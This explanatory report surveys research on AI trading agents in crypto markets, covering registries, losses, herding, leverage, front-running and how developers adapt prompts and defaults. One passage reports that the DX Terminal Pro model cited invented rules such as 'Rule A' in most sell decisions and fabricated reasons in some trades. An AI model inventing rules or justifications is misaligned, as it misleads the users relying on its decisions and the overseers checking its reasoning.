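Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents on Base, gives each agent its own wallet. More than 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025, but the platform's team told Yu and colleagues that few could carry out advanced trades. A platform that also runs the model can keep a log linking each decision to a trade, as DX Terminal Pro did, though outsiders have to trust the log.

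Behaviour can reveal automation and common ownership. In one case on Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets, and each of them gave ten perfect reviews to ten agents. All but one then made no further transactions. A short script could do this, so the pattern doesn't show whether a language model was involved. Websites can study a visitor's network traffic as well as its behaviour, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) does, but blockchains don't record network traffic. Researchers could train software to recognise AI traders from their transactions, but they would first need a reliable list of AI traders.

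Hardware attestation uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip. The chip signs a proof that a particular program is running there unmodified (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). A blockchain program can check this proof before accepting an agent's trade (*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, 2025), but anyone relying on the proof must still trust the chip's manufacturer.

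*AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes proof that certain code is running from proof that a certain model produced an answer. If the attested program queries a model on another company's server, the chip's proof covers only the program. The program might also accept commands from its owner, so someone has to read the code to find out who can control the trades.

### What does the agent registry contain?

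The largest public list of AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries. The registries opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026 and on other blockchains soon after. Anyone can register an agent and receive a transferable token that represents it. The token is supposed to point to a file describing the agent and its services.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

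| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The last row covers roughly 12,000 registrations, or 7% of the total. The paper's summary calls these services "live", but the count includes any registration whose file lists a service, so some may not work. The count may also miss agents that trade only for their owners, since they have no reason to offer services to strangers. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how many agents offer services than of how many trade.

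Many registrations came in batches. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 registrations, almost half the total. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses, so the party that registers an agent may not be the one that runs it.

The descriptions in the files are also a poor guide. About two thirds of the registrations with a usable description advertise trading or related financial services, mainly because two templates are repeated many times on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 0.9% of agents had both a fairly complete file and an owner who had done anything with the registration after setting it up. This figure measures how well owners maintain their registrations, which may have little to do with how often their agents trade.

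The registry lets other users review agents, but the reviews don't help separate real agents from placeholders. At least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task, and the median cost of posting one was under 6 cents. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probably coordinated because their first money came from a common source. Some of these may be false positives, since unrelated people who withdraw from the same exchange can also share a source.

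*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 registrations on 26 blockchains in August 2026. Its totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than those from May, so the two studies must use different counting methods, and comparing them can't show how fast the registry grew.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether registered agents used their wallets. They sampled agents that offered tools for other AI programs to call, and traced them to 605 wallets. Of these, 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since January 1. Some of this activity may have had nothing to do with the agents, because the period starts four weeks before the registry opened. Also, when an agent listed no wallet, they used its owner's, which may be a person's ordinary account.

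### Do AI agents make a fifth of all transactions?

*Will Agents take over DeFi?* (2026), a report by the crypto investment firm DWF Ventures, says that "automation and agent activities" make up about 19% of all on-chain activity. It attributes the figure to unnamed reports and gives no method. The category includes conventional bots, so AI agents could account for almost none of the 19%, even if that figure is right.

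The report doesn't define "activity" either, and the choice of measure matters. It also says bots generate over 76% of the volume of stablecoin transfers (payments in tokens such as USDC).

The same percentage appeared in 2025 as a measure of app use. Digital Watch's *AI crypto apps see explosive user growth in 2025* reports an estimate by the analytics firm DappRadar that AI apps accounted for 19% of blockchain-app use, with 4.5 million daily users. Someone who asks an AI app a question counts as a user even if no model makes a trade. There is no evidence that DWF Ventures took its number from this estimate, but neither figure supports the claim that AI agents make a fifth of all transactions.

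AI agents could make a large share of transactions without controlling much money. DWF Ventures estimates that users had deposited just over $39 million directly with agents. About $19 million of this was with Giza, whose agents move deposits between lending services in search of better interest rates. Giza's agents had traded over $4 billion, about 200 times their deposits.

### How many AI investment projects trade by themselves?

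Yu and colleagues started with about 1,900 crypto projects that a market-data site had tagged as AI, and added companies from a fundraising database. They kept projects that used blockchain-based financial services, had investment as their main purpose and described themselves as using AI. This left 1,035, from which they chose 10 to examine closely:

| What the project does | Number | Projects |
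|---|---|---|
| Trades actively with pooled funds | 3 | Axelrod, ai16z/Eliza, Alpha Arena |
| Moves deposits between interest-paying services | 2 | Axal, Giza |
| Gives advice or simulates trades | 5 | AIXBT, Numerai Crypto, Surf, TrueNorth, Truth Terminal |

The researchers could not independently verify that any of the ten traded without human help. Four, including all three active traders, had public wallet addresses, but these showed only the wallets' transactions.

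The share of all 1,035 AI investment projects that trade actively could be quite different from the sample's 30%, because Yu and colleagues deliberately picked large projects of different kinds. Their interviews suggest the share is low. The Virtuals team said that most agents on the platform were basic connections to other services, and the ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Both teams had an interest in promoting agents, which makes these admissions more credible.

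### Treasuries up, token holders down

Yu and colleagues also calculated profits for 11 projects on Solana, only some of which were among the ten. Each project kept its investments in a wallet called a treasury and had its own token, which the public could buy. At the end of February 2026, the treasuries were up $34.3 million in total, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens were down $191.7 million.

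The calculation matches each sale with the oldest tokens in the wallet and values unsold tokens at the current price. Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 150 at $2. It gains $100 on the first 100 tokens and loses $50 on the next 50. If the price then falls to 20 cents, the remaining 50 tokens, which cost $150, are worth $10, and the wallet has lost $90 overall.

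Because the data contain daily balances rather than individual trades, the method treats every increase in a balance as a purchase at that day's price. A founder who receives a million free tokens when the price is $1 appears to have spent $1 million. If the token then falls by 93%, the average drop from the peak among these projects, the founder appears to have lost $930,000. Transfers between two wallets with the same owner cancel out in the total, but they can make one person look like both a winner and a loser.

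The holders' losses are not the agents' trading losses, because holders and treasuries owned different things. A holder of the ai16z token made or lost money on the price of that token, while the treasury mostly held others. The results did not move together:

| Project | Wallets | Holders' total result | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$166 million | Gained |
| ai16z/Eliza | 323,320 | −$4.5 million | Gained |
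| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | Gained |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | Lost |
| Seven others | 81,642 | −$54 million | Several lost |

The treasuries were also tiny compared with the tokens' market value. The ai16z token was worth $2.7 billion at its peak, but the treasury never held more than $23 million. Even if holders had been entitled to the whole treasury, doubling it would have added less than 1% of the token's peak value, so holders' results depended mainly on when they bought and sold.

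Most of the net loss comes from Aiccelerate DAO, which had only about 1% of the wallets. Multiplying its average loss by its number of wallets gives $166 million, or 87% of the total. One of its wallets shows a loss of $56.7 million. That wallet may belong to an investor who paid that much or to an insider who received the tokens free, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

The net figure is also much smaller than the gains and losses behind it. About 259,000 wallets gained roughly $2.2 billion and 575,000 lost roughly $2.4 billion. The top 1% of the winners took 81% of the gains. The typical holder lost very little. The median result for ai16z, for example, was a loss of $3.93.

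The treasuries' gain is weak evidence of trading skill. The gain includes unsold tokens at market prices, and many were small tokens whose prices would fall if a treasury sold a large holding. The study compares the projects' own tokens with holding SOL, but makes no such comparison for the treasuries. People may also have chosen some or all of the trades.

### Can others front-run a known agent?

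An agent with a public wallet is easier to audit but may also be easier to exploit. Yu and colleagues say that agents with publicly observable wallets are vulnerable to front-running, in which someone trades ahead of them. They cite *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026), which Yu and Zhao also worked on. That paper's formal result is narrower, because it applies only if others can predict the agent's next trade. A public wallet reveals past trades, which help others predict the next one only if the agent follows a pattern.

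Suppose an agent correctly expects ETH to rise from 2,000 to 2,200 USDC. It can buy ETH from the pool until the price there reaches 2,200 and make 4,765 USDC, as the arbitrageur did in the earlier example, except that the agent buys before the price rises elsewhere. Anyone who can run the same strategy can buy that ETH first and take the whole profit. Using a private channel doesn't prevent this, because the copier doesn't need to see the agent's transaction.

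A copier loses money if the agent's forecast is wrong. A sandwich attack avoids this risk, but the agent can defend itself by refusing to pay more than the current price. Fábrega and colleagues show that this defence works if the two meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, the attacker can threaten to block every trade by pushing the price above the agent's limit. Carrying out this threat costs the attacker money, so it has to commit in advance, perhaps through a blockchain program. The agent then does better by accepting a slightly worse price and letting the attacker keep part of the profit. The proof uses a simplified game and gives no estimate of how large that part would be.

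Fábrega and colleagues also simulated a trader that knew future prices, using Uniswap data from June 2024 to July 2025. In their main examples, the trader started with 300 ETH:

| What the attacker knew | What the attacker did | Trader's lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| The whole strategy | Copied each trade one block earlier | Nearly all |
| The whole strategy | Sandwiched each trade | 27.6% |
| Only whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale | Sandwiched each trade | 17.8% |

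Real AI agents don't know future prices, so copying them would usually be far less profitable. Sandwich attacks don't depend on good forecasts, but they aren't profitable on small trades. Language models' answers also vary, which makes their trades harder to predict. That may not be enough protection, because the simulated attacker still profited when the trader chose its trading times at random.

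Keeping the strategy secret creates a different risk, because the agent's creator still knows what it will buy and can trade ahead of its investors. Fábrega and colleagues call this choice between public and private strategies the "CoinAlg Bind", after their term for collective investment algorithms. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that investor-protection rules in regulated markets discourage insiders from exploiting a secret strategy, so firms there can keep theirs private.

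As a partial substitute, Fábrega and colleagues propose running the agent on secure hardware and adding a public program that picks at random among its possible trades. Even the agent's creator would then not know exactly what it was about to do, but the agent would sometimes make a less profitable trade.

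## What did thousands of AI agents do when given trading accounts?

Most of the accounts lost money. The typical account lost more to losing trades than to fees, and where agents could use leverage, a small share of positions caused most of the losses. Nobody appears to have measured how much AI agents lose to sandwich attacks or other MEV.

The longest record comes from the DX Research Group, which ran DX Terminal Pro and later a second group of agents on the exchange Hyperliquid. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) cover both, from February to August 2026, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work for the group and were reporting on their own products, though the results don't make the products look good.

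### DX Terminal Pro's 3,505 vaults

DX Terminal Pro ran for 21 days from February 26, 2026. Each owner deposited ETH in a vault, and an agent running Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model traded it for 12 memecoins (joke tokens) in Uniswap pools on Base. About every five minutes, the model chose to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners could change settings, write strategies and withdraw unspent ETH, but they could not choose ordinary trades. Each swap cost 2.3%.

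The median vault ended with 0.492 times its stake, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Yet owners withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ETH they had deposited, or 92%. This share can be much higher than the median because large vaults have more weight in it. For example, if three owners deposit 1, 1 and 8 ETH and withdraw 0.5, 0.5 and 8.2, they recover 92% of their ETH in total, but the median vault loses half. Some of the withdrawn ETH may also never have been traded.

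Barton and colleagues reported in their earlier paper that owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who told the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among the 87 owners who used the settings but never the chat, 41% made a profit. Owners chose how to use the system, and these 87 were the most successful of several groups, so experience or luck could explain part of the difference.

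### How the agents herded

Of the 3,454 active vaults, 1,544 bought a token called FEET within one hour on March 1. This was around 30 times the usual pace, since the event's roughly 300,000 on-chain actions averaged about 50 per token per hour. The agents could not message each other, but they all ran the same model on the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that other agents saw next.

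The researchers also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. That threshold is low, since the average token had about eight trades every ten minutes. The largest cascade is better evidence of herding, with 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN and a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales.

Vaults' holdings also became more alike. The average overlap between two vaults (tokens held by both, divided by tokens held by either) rose from 30% to 47%. Some of this increase was probably automatic, because the event periodically eliminated the weakest token and left fewer to choose from. Despite this growing similarity, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying and others were selling the same token, because their settings, strategies and holdings differed.

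Herding in an AMM moves money from late buyers to early ones. Suppose ten agents each spend 10,000 USDC on ETH in the fee-free example pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. The first pays 2,010 USDC per ETH and the tenth pays about 2,195. If the first buyer then sells before anyone else, it gets 10,913 USDC, and the other nine share the loss. This may help explain how the typical vault could lose half its stake while most of the ETH returned to owners.

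### The fleet on Hyperliquid

The second group of agents traded on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain and matches buyers with sellers through an order book. The record covers June 8 to August 15, 2026. Users created between 500 and 599 agents, and roughly 100 were active at a time. The agents traded perpetual futures, which are bets with no expiry date on an asset's price.

These contracts allow leverage. With 5 times leverage, a trader who puts up $1,000 can hold a $5,000 position. If the price moves about 20% against the trader, the $1,000 is lost and the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

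Most agents had paper accounts, which started with an imaginary $10,000 and followed live prices. Barton and colleagues compared the fleet with human traders on Hyperliquid whose accounts held between $1,000 and $100,000:

| Mid-August 2026 | AI agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median time a position was open | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
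| Accounts ahead for the week | 15% | 53% |
| Trades that bet on a rising price | About 78% | About 60% |

This comparison is weaker than it looks. The retail traders came from a leaderboard, which probably favours successful ones, and the win rates cover only four days. The nine-point gap would be more than three standard errors if the 353 agent trades were independent, but trades on the same day share the same market. Barton and colleagues warn that ignoring this made their own margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. The same correction shrinks the gap to about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The agents also bet on rising prices more often, so a few days of falling prices would have hurt them more.

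The evidence that the fleet lost money is stronger. The fleet was down $217,000 by July 26, and no user was ahead when the researchers checked on July 12.

The agents would probably have done worse in real trading. Their paper accounts paid no slippage and none of the regular payments that holders of these contracts make to each other, and the software liquidated losing positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would have. The results also provide little evidence about other models, because 86 of the 91 agents active on July 22 ran Qwen 3.7 Plus.

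### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had been moving in the 24 hours before the trade. Median leverage was 5 times in every group. The calmest and wildest groups compare as follows:

| | Calmest sixth | Wildest sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical price movement per hour | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 times | 5 times |
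| Median position | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Share liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

In a market that typically moves 0.31% an hour, or about 1.5% a day, a 20% loss would require a move 13 times the size of a typical day's. In a market that moves 1.75% an hour, or about 8.6% a day, it would require a move only 2.3 times the size of a typical day's. The agents held larger positions in the more volatile markets, where a cautious trader would use less leverage.

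Agents told to follow price momentum and trade as often as possible held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. Momentum agents set to trade less often had none in 411 positions.

The agents also kept little of their gains. Of all positions, 43.2% were at least 3% ahead at some point within 24 hours, but 49.3% of those closed at a loss. Hindsight exaggerates this failure, because even a random trader will often pass up a better price than the one they finally take. Agents also often closed positions within a few hours, so if the researchers kept tracking the price after that, some of these gains came too late for the agent to take. A fixed rule for closing positions would have earned 0.39% more per position, but none of the 16 rules the researchers tested would have made the fleet profitable.

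### Alpha Arena

The best-known public contest is Alpha Arena, run by the US company Nof1. In its first season, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid for 17 days from October 18, 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that every model received the same instructions and fresh market data every two to three minutes, but no news. They could bet on six large cryptocurrencies, with up to 20 times leverage. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the final results:

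| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Together, the six lost about $16,800 of their $60,000, or 28%. Qwen made only 43 trades and Gemini made 238.

A second contest, called season 1.5, began on November 20, 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks. Each model had four $10,000 accounts with different rules. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and their combined value fell by about a third, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, a 34.6% gain in an account where it could see how its rivals were doing. It returned 12.1% across all four accounts, so the other three gained less than 5% on average. Grok made 158 trades in its best account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same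 rules. Qwen had made just 43 in the whole first season, so a model's behaviour in one contest is a poor guide to the next.

ThinkAdvisor also cites the blog Flat Circle, which tracked 11 trading contests for AI models. Every contest had at least one model that made a profit, but the median model made a profit in only two.

Nof1 had not started the second full season of Alpha Arena by late November 2026, so the contest has no results for the newest models. In June 2026 the DX Research Group tested Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7 on 416 market situations from its records. Each model's choices were on average about 2.6% worse than the best available ones, and the differences between the models were too small to distinguish from chance. The test replayed past situations, so it does not show how the models would perform with real money.

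### Why can't a short contest show skill?

Luck can easily swamp skill over a few weeks. Suppose an account typically moves by $\sigma$ a day and the trader's skill adds $\mu$ a day on average. After $T$ days, skill has added about $\mu T$, while luck has typically added or removed $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. Skill is twice as large as luck only when

$$T = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

If an account moves 5% a day, luck alone typically produces a gain or loss of about 21% over 17 days, close to Qwen's whole gain. If skill adds 0.1% a day, or about 44% a year, the contest would have to last 10,000 days to distinguish it from luck. Even if skill added 0.5% a day, enough to multiply a trader's money sixfold in a year, it would take 400 days.

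The first season of Alpha Arena shows how much results depend on the end date. On October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money (Ross, 2025, *Zero alpha*). About a week later, most of those gains were gone. Ross simulated random trading in the same assets, with similar leverage and frequency, and found that it matched the leading model's mid-contest profit about 10% of the time. Among six independent random traders, at least one would do that well about 47% of the time. The models' final results also looked no better than random.

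Repeating the same test shows the role of luck more directly. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models trading US stocks in simulations of three past markets, each about a year long. Two runs of the same model, with only the random seed changed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 market, the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. After subtracting what the agents earned from general movements in the market and in types of stock, Wang found no statistically significant skill in any of the 91 runs. These accounts used no leverage, so results in crypto contests would probably vary much more.

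The DX Research Group saw similar variation on Hyperliquid. One pair of setups differed only in that their schedules were 15 minutes apart, but one lost $88 and the other gained $21.

Some contests have produced better results. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI agents made money in live tests with stocks and cryptocurrencies, often more than buying and holding would have made. One agent using GPT-4.1 gained 40.8% on Tesla shares. But no agent or model was consistently best. With so many combinations of agents, models and assets, a few would do very well by luck.

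Public results may also miss the best agents, since anyone with a profitable one has a reason to keep it secret. Magis makes this point in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, but finds that the public projects have done no better than chance.

### Where did the money go?

The available figures allow only a rough breakdown:

| | DX Terminal Pro | Hyperliquid fleet | Alpha Arena, season 1 |
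|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 395 ETH not withdrawn | $217,000 | About $16,800 |
| Fees | About 230 ETH | $69,000 | Unknown |
| Losing bets, after subtracting gains | At most about 165 ETH | $148,000 | Unknown |
| Leverage | None | Typically 5 times | Up to 20 times |
| Predatory traders | Not measured | None on paper accounts | Not measured |

**Fees** made up about a third of the Hyperliquid fleet's losses. Barton and colleagues calculated that the fleet would still have lost $148,000 without them. In DX Terminal Pro, fees of 2.3% on the $20 million traded come to $460,000, or about 230 ETH at around $2,000 each, though the operator may have returned some of this to players.

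Unless small vaults traded far more than average for their size, the median vault lost money mainly to falling token prices rather than to fees. Vaults on average traded about twice what their owners deposited, which would cost less than 5% of the deposit in fees. A vault would have to swap its entire balance about 30 times to lose half of it to fees alone. Much of the money lost to falling prices probably went to other vaults that had sold earlier.

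Fees mattered more in Alpha Arena's trial runs, where Nof1 says agents traded too often and lost their small gains to trading costs. Nof1 changed the instructions before the contest to encourage fewer, larger trades.

**Bad bets** account for the other two thirds of the Hyperliquid fleet's losses. Agents tended to buy what had just gone up. Assets had moved 1.4% in the direction the agents bet over the previous four hours, but moved 0.07% the other way over the next four, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Barton and colleagues found no strategy, prompt or group of users that was reliably profitable. This suggests that the agents couldn't predict prices, but it doesn't show that they were worse than random traders, so some of the $148,000 may have been bad luck.

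**Leverage** made agents lose about five times as much on a price move as they would have lost by putting up the same money without it. The 205 liquidated positions were 3.2% of all positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses (the total lost on losing positions, before subtracting gains). These losses overlap with those from the bad bets, so the 74% can't be added to the other shares.

### Did searchers prey on the agents?

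These trading records provide very little evidence about sandwich attacks. A paper trade never reaches the exchange, so nobody can exploit it. The real trades on Hyperliquid went through an order book, where the AMM sandwich described earlier does not directly apply. Faster traders may still have profited from the agents' slow reactions, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

DX Terminal Pro used AMM pools, but only the event's agents traded in them during normal operation, and outsiders can't normally see pending trades on Base.

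Research on AI agents as victims of MEV is still theoretical. Alqithami argues that agents could become a steady source of profit for searchers because they repeat similar trades. Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, call the subject unexplored and test it with a simulation. The simulated attacker used an agent's last 20 trades to predict the timing and route of the next one. It was right every time when the agent followed a fixed pattern and 54% of the time when the agent varied its behaviour moderately. The agent followed simple rules and did not use a language model, so these percentages may not apply to real AI agents.

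Researchers could measure the losses by checking known AI-agent wallets against existing lists of sandwich victims for Ethereum and Solana. They would also need a comparison group of human traders who made similar-sized trades in the same pools, and a more reliable list of AI-agent wallets than the public registries provide.

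## Where does adaptation happen after AI agents lose money?

Adaptation happens mostly in software that the agents do not control. The best evidence of smaller losses comes from a default setting that an exchange's developers changed, and there is little sign that agents learn to lose less from their own trades. A loss can change later behaviour in five places:

| What changes | Who changes it | How fast | Evidence of smaller losses |
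|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings of wallets and exchanges | Their developers | Slow to arrive, then immediate for everyone who keeps the default | Good, for one exchange |
| The agent's prompts and tools | The agent's developers, or a second model | Days | Behaviour clearly changes, but the effect on losses is less certain |
| The agent's memory | The agent | By the next decision | Mixed |
| Model weights | Developers who retrain the model | When they release a new version | Early tests only |
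| The supply of money | Owners | Whenever they withdraw | Almost none |

### Do people learn from being sandwiched?

AI agents can be compared with people who trade for themselves. Mancino and Rezzoli followed 36,205 Ethereum addresses after their first sandwich attack in the public mempool, using transactions from November 2024 to February 2025. Within 60 days, 37.2% of the addresses had adopted private routing, and after a seventh attack, over 54% had. Mancino and Rezzoli describe this rise as a learning effect.

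However, private routing was becoming more common overall, rising from 31.8% of all Ethereum transactions in November to 50.1% in February. The study has no comparison group of similar traders who weren't attacked. If a wallet switched its users to a private channel by default, some victims would have adopted one without knowing about the attack.

Addresses that suffered more sandwiches also sent more transactions, which gave them more chances to use a private channel for unrelated reasons. If each transaction had a 5% chance of going through a private channel, regardless of earlier sandwiches, a trader who sent 9 transactions in 60 days would have a 37% chance of using one at least once, and a trader who sent 15 would have a 54% chance. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that activity alone could produce the whole rise.

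Victims who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't. A randomly chosen victim from the group with larger losses would have lost more than one from the other group only about 52% of the time. Few victims stopped trading altogether. The study reports that about 7.5% sent no transaction in the 60 days after a first attack, although its counts imply 5.8%. After later attacks, the share was 1% to 2%. Many victims traded again the same day, probably without noticing the attack.

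### What a better default did

Traders can also lose less without learning anything. On March 16, 2023, Uniswap replaced its default slippage tolerance of 0.5% with one it calculates for each trade from the trade's size and network fees. *The Power of Default* (Chemaya, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared traders' losses before and after the change, using Sushiswap, a rival exchange that kept its 0.5% default, as a control.

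A transaction does not contain the slippage tolerance as a percentage, so Chemaya and colleagues calculated it by comparing the trader's minimum with the pool's price when the transaction entered the mempool. They covered 1.19 million Uniswap trades and 19,111 Sushiswap trades from March 2023. Uniswap traders' losses fell by about 54.7% overall, and by about 90% among those who kept the default.

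This is stronger evidence than the study of sandwich victims, because traders on both exchanges faced the same market. The size of the effect is less certain. Only 24% of the Uniswap trades used the default, so if the change helped only those trades, they must have accounted for about 61% of the losses before it. That is possible, but some of the fall in losses may have had another cause. USDC had dropped well below $1 a few days before the change, and a small Sushiswap sample can correct only roughly for such turbulence.

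Uniswap's developers made this change more than three years after Zhou and colleagues told them about sandwich attacks in November 2019. The new default protected even people making their first trade. Uniswap (2025) describes the same approach in its current web app, with tolerances that usually fall between 0.1% and 5%. An AI agent that trades through a developer toolkit gets the toolkit's default instead, such as the 1% and 3% settings described earlier, and benefits only if the toolkit's developers make a similar change.

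### What the DX developers changed

Before DX Terminal Pro opened, its developers revised the agents' prompt 24 times in about three weeks. Barton and colleagues describe how the developers looked for a recurring mistake in test runs, changed a small part of the prompt and replayed the same 3,000 recorded situations. The market data and holdings stayed the same, so a consistent change in behaviour must have come from the new wording.

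One recurring mistake was citing rules that nobody had written, such as "Rule A". The model did this in 57% of its decisions to sell. The developers removed law-like wording, told the model that its earlier decisions were not precedents, and banned invented rules. The share fell to 3%.

In another revision, the developers moved the sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The sentence and the model stayed the same, but the share of the model's explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. The model could also focus too much on fees. In testing, fees were the main reason for 32.5% of its decisions to do nothing. The developers reduced this share to below 10% by mentioning the fee alongside typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%.

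Explaining the event's rules produced the largest change. When the event eliminated its weakest token, holders received compensation, but the prompt put the token's falling price first. In one case, agents placed 4,938 orders in three hours to sell a token called DOGPANTS. After the developers put the compensation first, the share of ETH that test agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

These tests are strong evidence that prompts change behaviour, but none measured profit. Investing more ETH doesn't help if the investments lose money, as the median vault's did. The developers also learned from test runs rather than from their users' losses, and they kept the prompt and the model fixed during the 21-day event. Fabrications still fell from 13.3% to 6.1% of trades over that period, possibly because owners wrote clearer strategies or the mix of active agents changed.

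### Warnings and automatic limits

Asking a model to consider a risk was less effective than building a limit into the software. In the Hyperliquid fleet, the developers told agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange liquidated them. Barton and colleagues found that agents stated this distance for 45% of new positions but did not change their position sizes. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance and 1.2% of the others. The calculation probably did not cause the extra liquidations, since agents with aggressive strategies may have been more likely to state the distance.

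By contrast, the fixed closing rule mentioned earlier, which would have added 39 basis points per position, did not depend on the model's judgement. It closed each position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Liquidated positions, which were 3.2% of the total, would have done 717 basis points better on average, and the rest 16.6 basis points better:

$$0.032 \times 717 + 0.968 \times 16.6 \approx 39.$$

Almost 60% of the improvement therefore comes from avoiding liquidations. The estimate applies the rule to past positions, so it assumes the protective orders would have worked. In one 48-hour period, a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without these orders.

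The layout of a tool affected what agents traded. Their market summary listed the three assets that had risen most, and agents chose the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. Third- and fourth-ranked assets were otherwise similar, so the list probably caused the difference. A developer could change this behaviour by adding a fourth asset to the list, without the agent learning anything.

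### Can software rewrite the prompt?

A second language model can take over some of the developers' work. In *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one model read a trading agent's recent decisions and results and then rewrote its prompt, while the trading model's weights stayed fixed. The table shows returns from simulated trading in 15 large US stocks with GPT-5-mini.

| | January 2025 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
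|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | +5.10% | −6.60% | +6.84% |
| Fixed prompt, same tools | +3.30% | −4.71% | +4.86% |
| Buying and holding | +4.11% | −2.48% | +5.79% |

The agent with rewritten prompts did better than the fixed-prompt agent in the two months when stocks rose and worse in April, when stocks fell. In April, it began calculating measures of possible losses that the fixed-prompt agent never used, but it still lost more money. As with liquidation distances, calculating a risk did not ensure that the agent reduced it. Three separate months are too few to show whether rewriting prompts helps on average.

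### Why do agents struggle to learn from their own trades?

Memory lets an agent respond to a loss without a developer's help. The model writes a note after a trade, and the software adds relevant notes to later prompts. It is hard to work out which notes help.

Suppose the market rises 10% in a month. An agent that has read a certain note gains 10.1%, and would have gained 10% without it. Many systems credit the note with the whole 10.1%, although it contributed only 0.1 percentage points. If the market falls 10% the next month, these systems attribute the agent's loss to the same note.

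*MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) measured each note's contribution by having a model draft the same investment decision with and without it. In four tests, the credit usually given to notes correlated strongly with the market (0.91 to 0.97) but hardly at all with what the notes contributed (−0.03 to 0.11). On two of the three real-market benchmarks, every existing agent that learned from experience did worse than splitting the money equally among the available assets.

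The researchers' own system acts on its notes only after its estimates of the notes' value have predicted results on later dates. It learned to tell useful notes from misleading ones when the researchers planted both. On the two benchmarks where the other agents had failed, it did well mainly because it detected that it had learned nothing reliable, so it relied on its notes for at most 0.6% of decisions and otherwise stayed close to the equal split.

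*FinEvolveBench* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also found no consistent benefit from experience when models predicted the movements of 31 Chinese industry indices over 300 trading days. The paper contrasts markets with programming, where a failed test shows what went wrong and the same fix often works again. Market feedback is noisy and arrives late, and events rarely repeat closely enough for an old lesson to apply.

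Some results are more favourable. *AEL* (2026) reports that memory raised an agent's average Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 1.35 to 1.68 over five runs, and that adding reflection on past failures raised it to 2.13. In *TrustTrade* (2026), memory with reflection reduced risk in simulated trading but also slightly reduced returns.

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for 30 days on paper-trading accounts in live crypto and US stock markets. The table compares each model's results with and without memory, in percentage points. Tail loss measures the size of an account's worst losses.

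| Model | Notes kept | Change in return | Reduction in tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | −1.46 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41 | +1.90 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | −1.32 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | +2.91 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | −6.50 | 0.38 |

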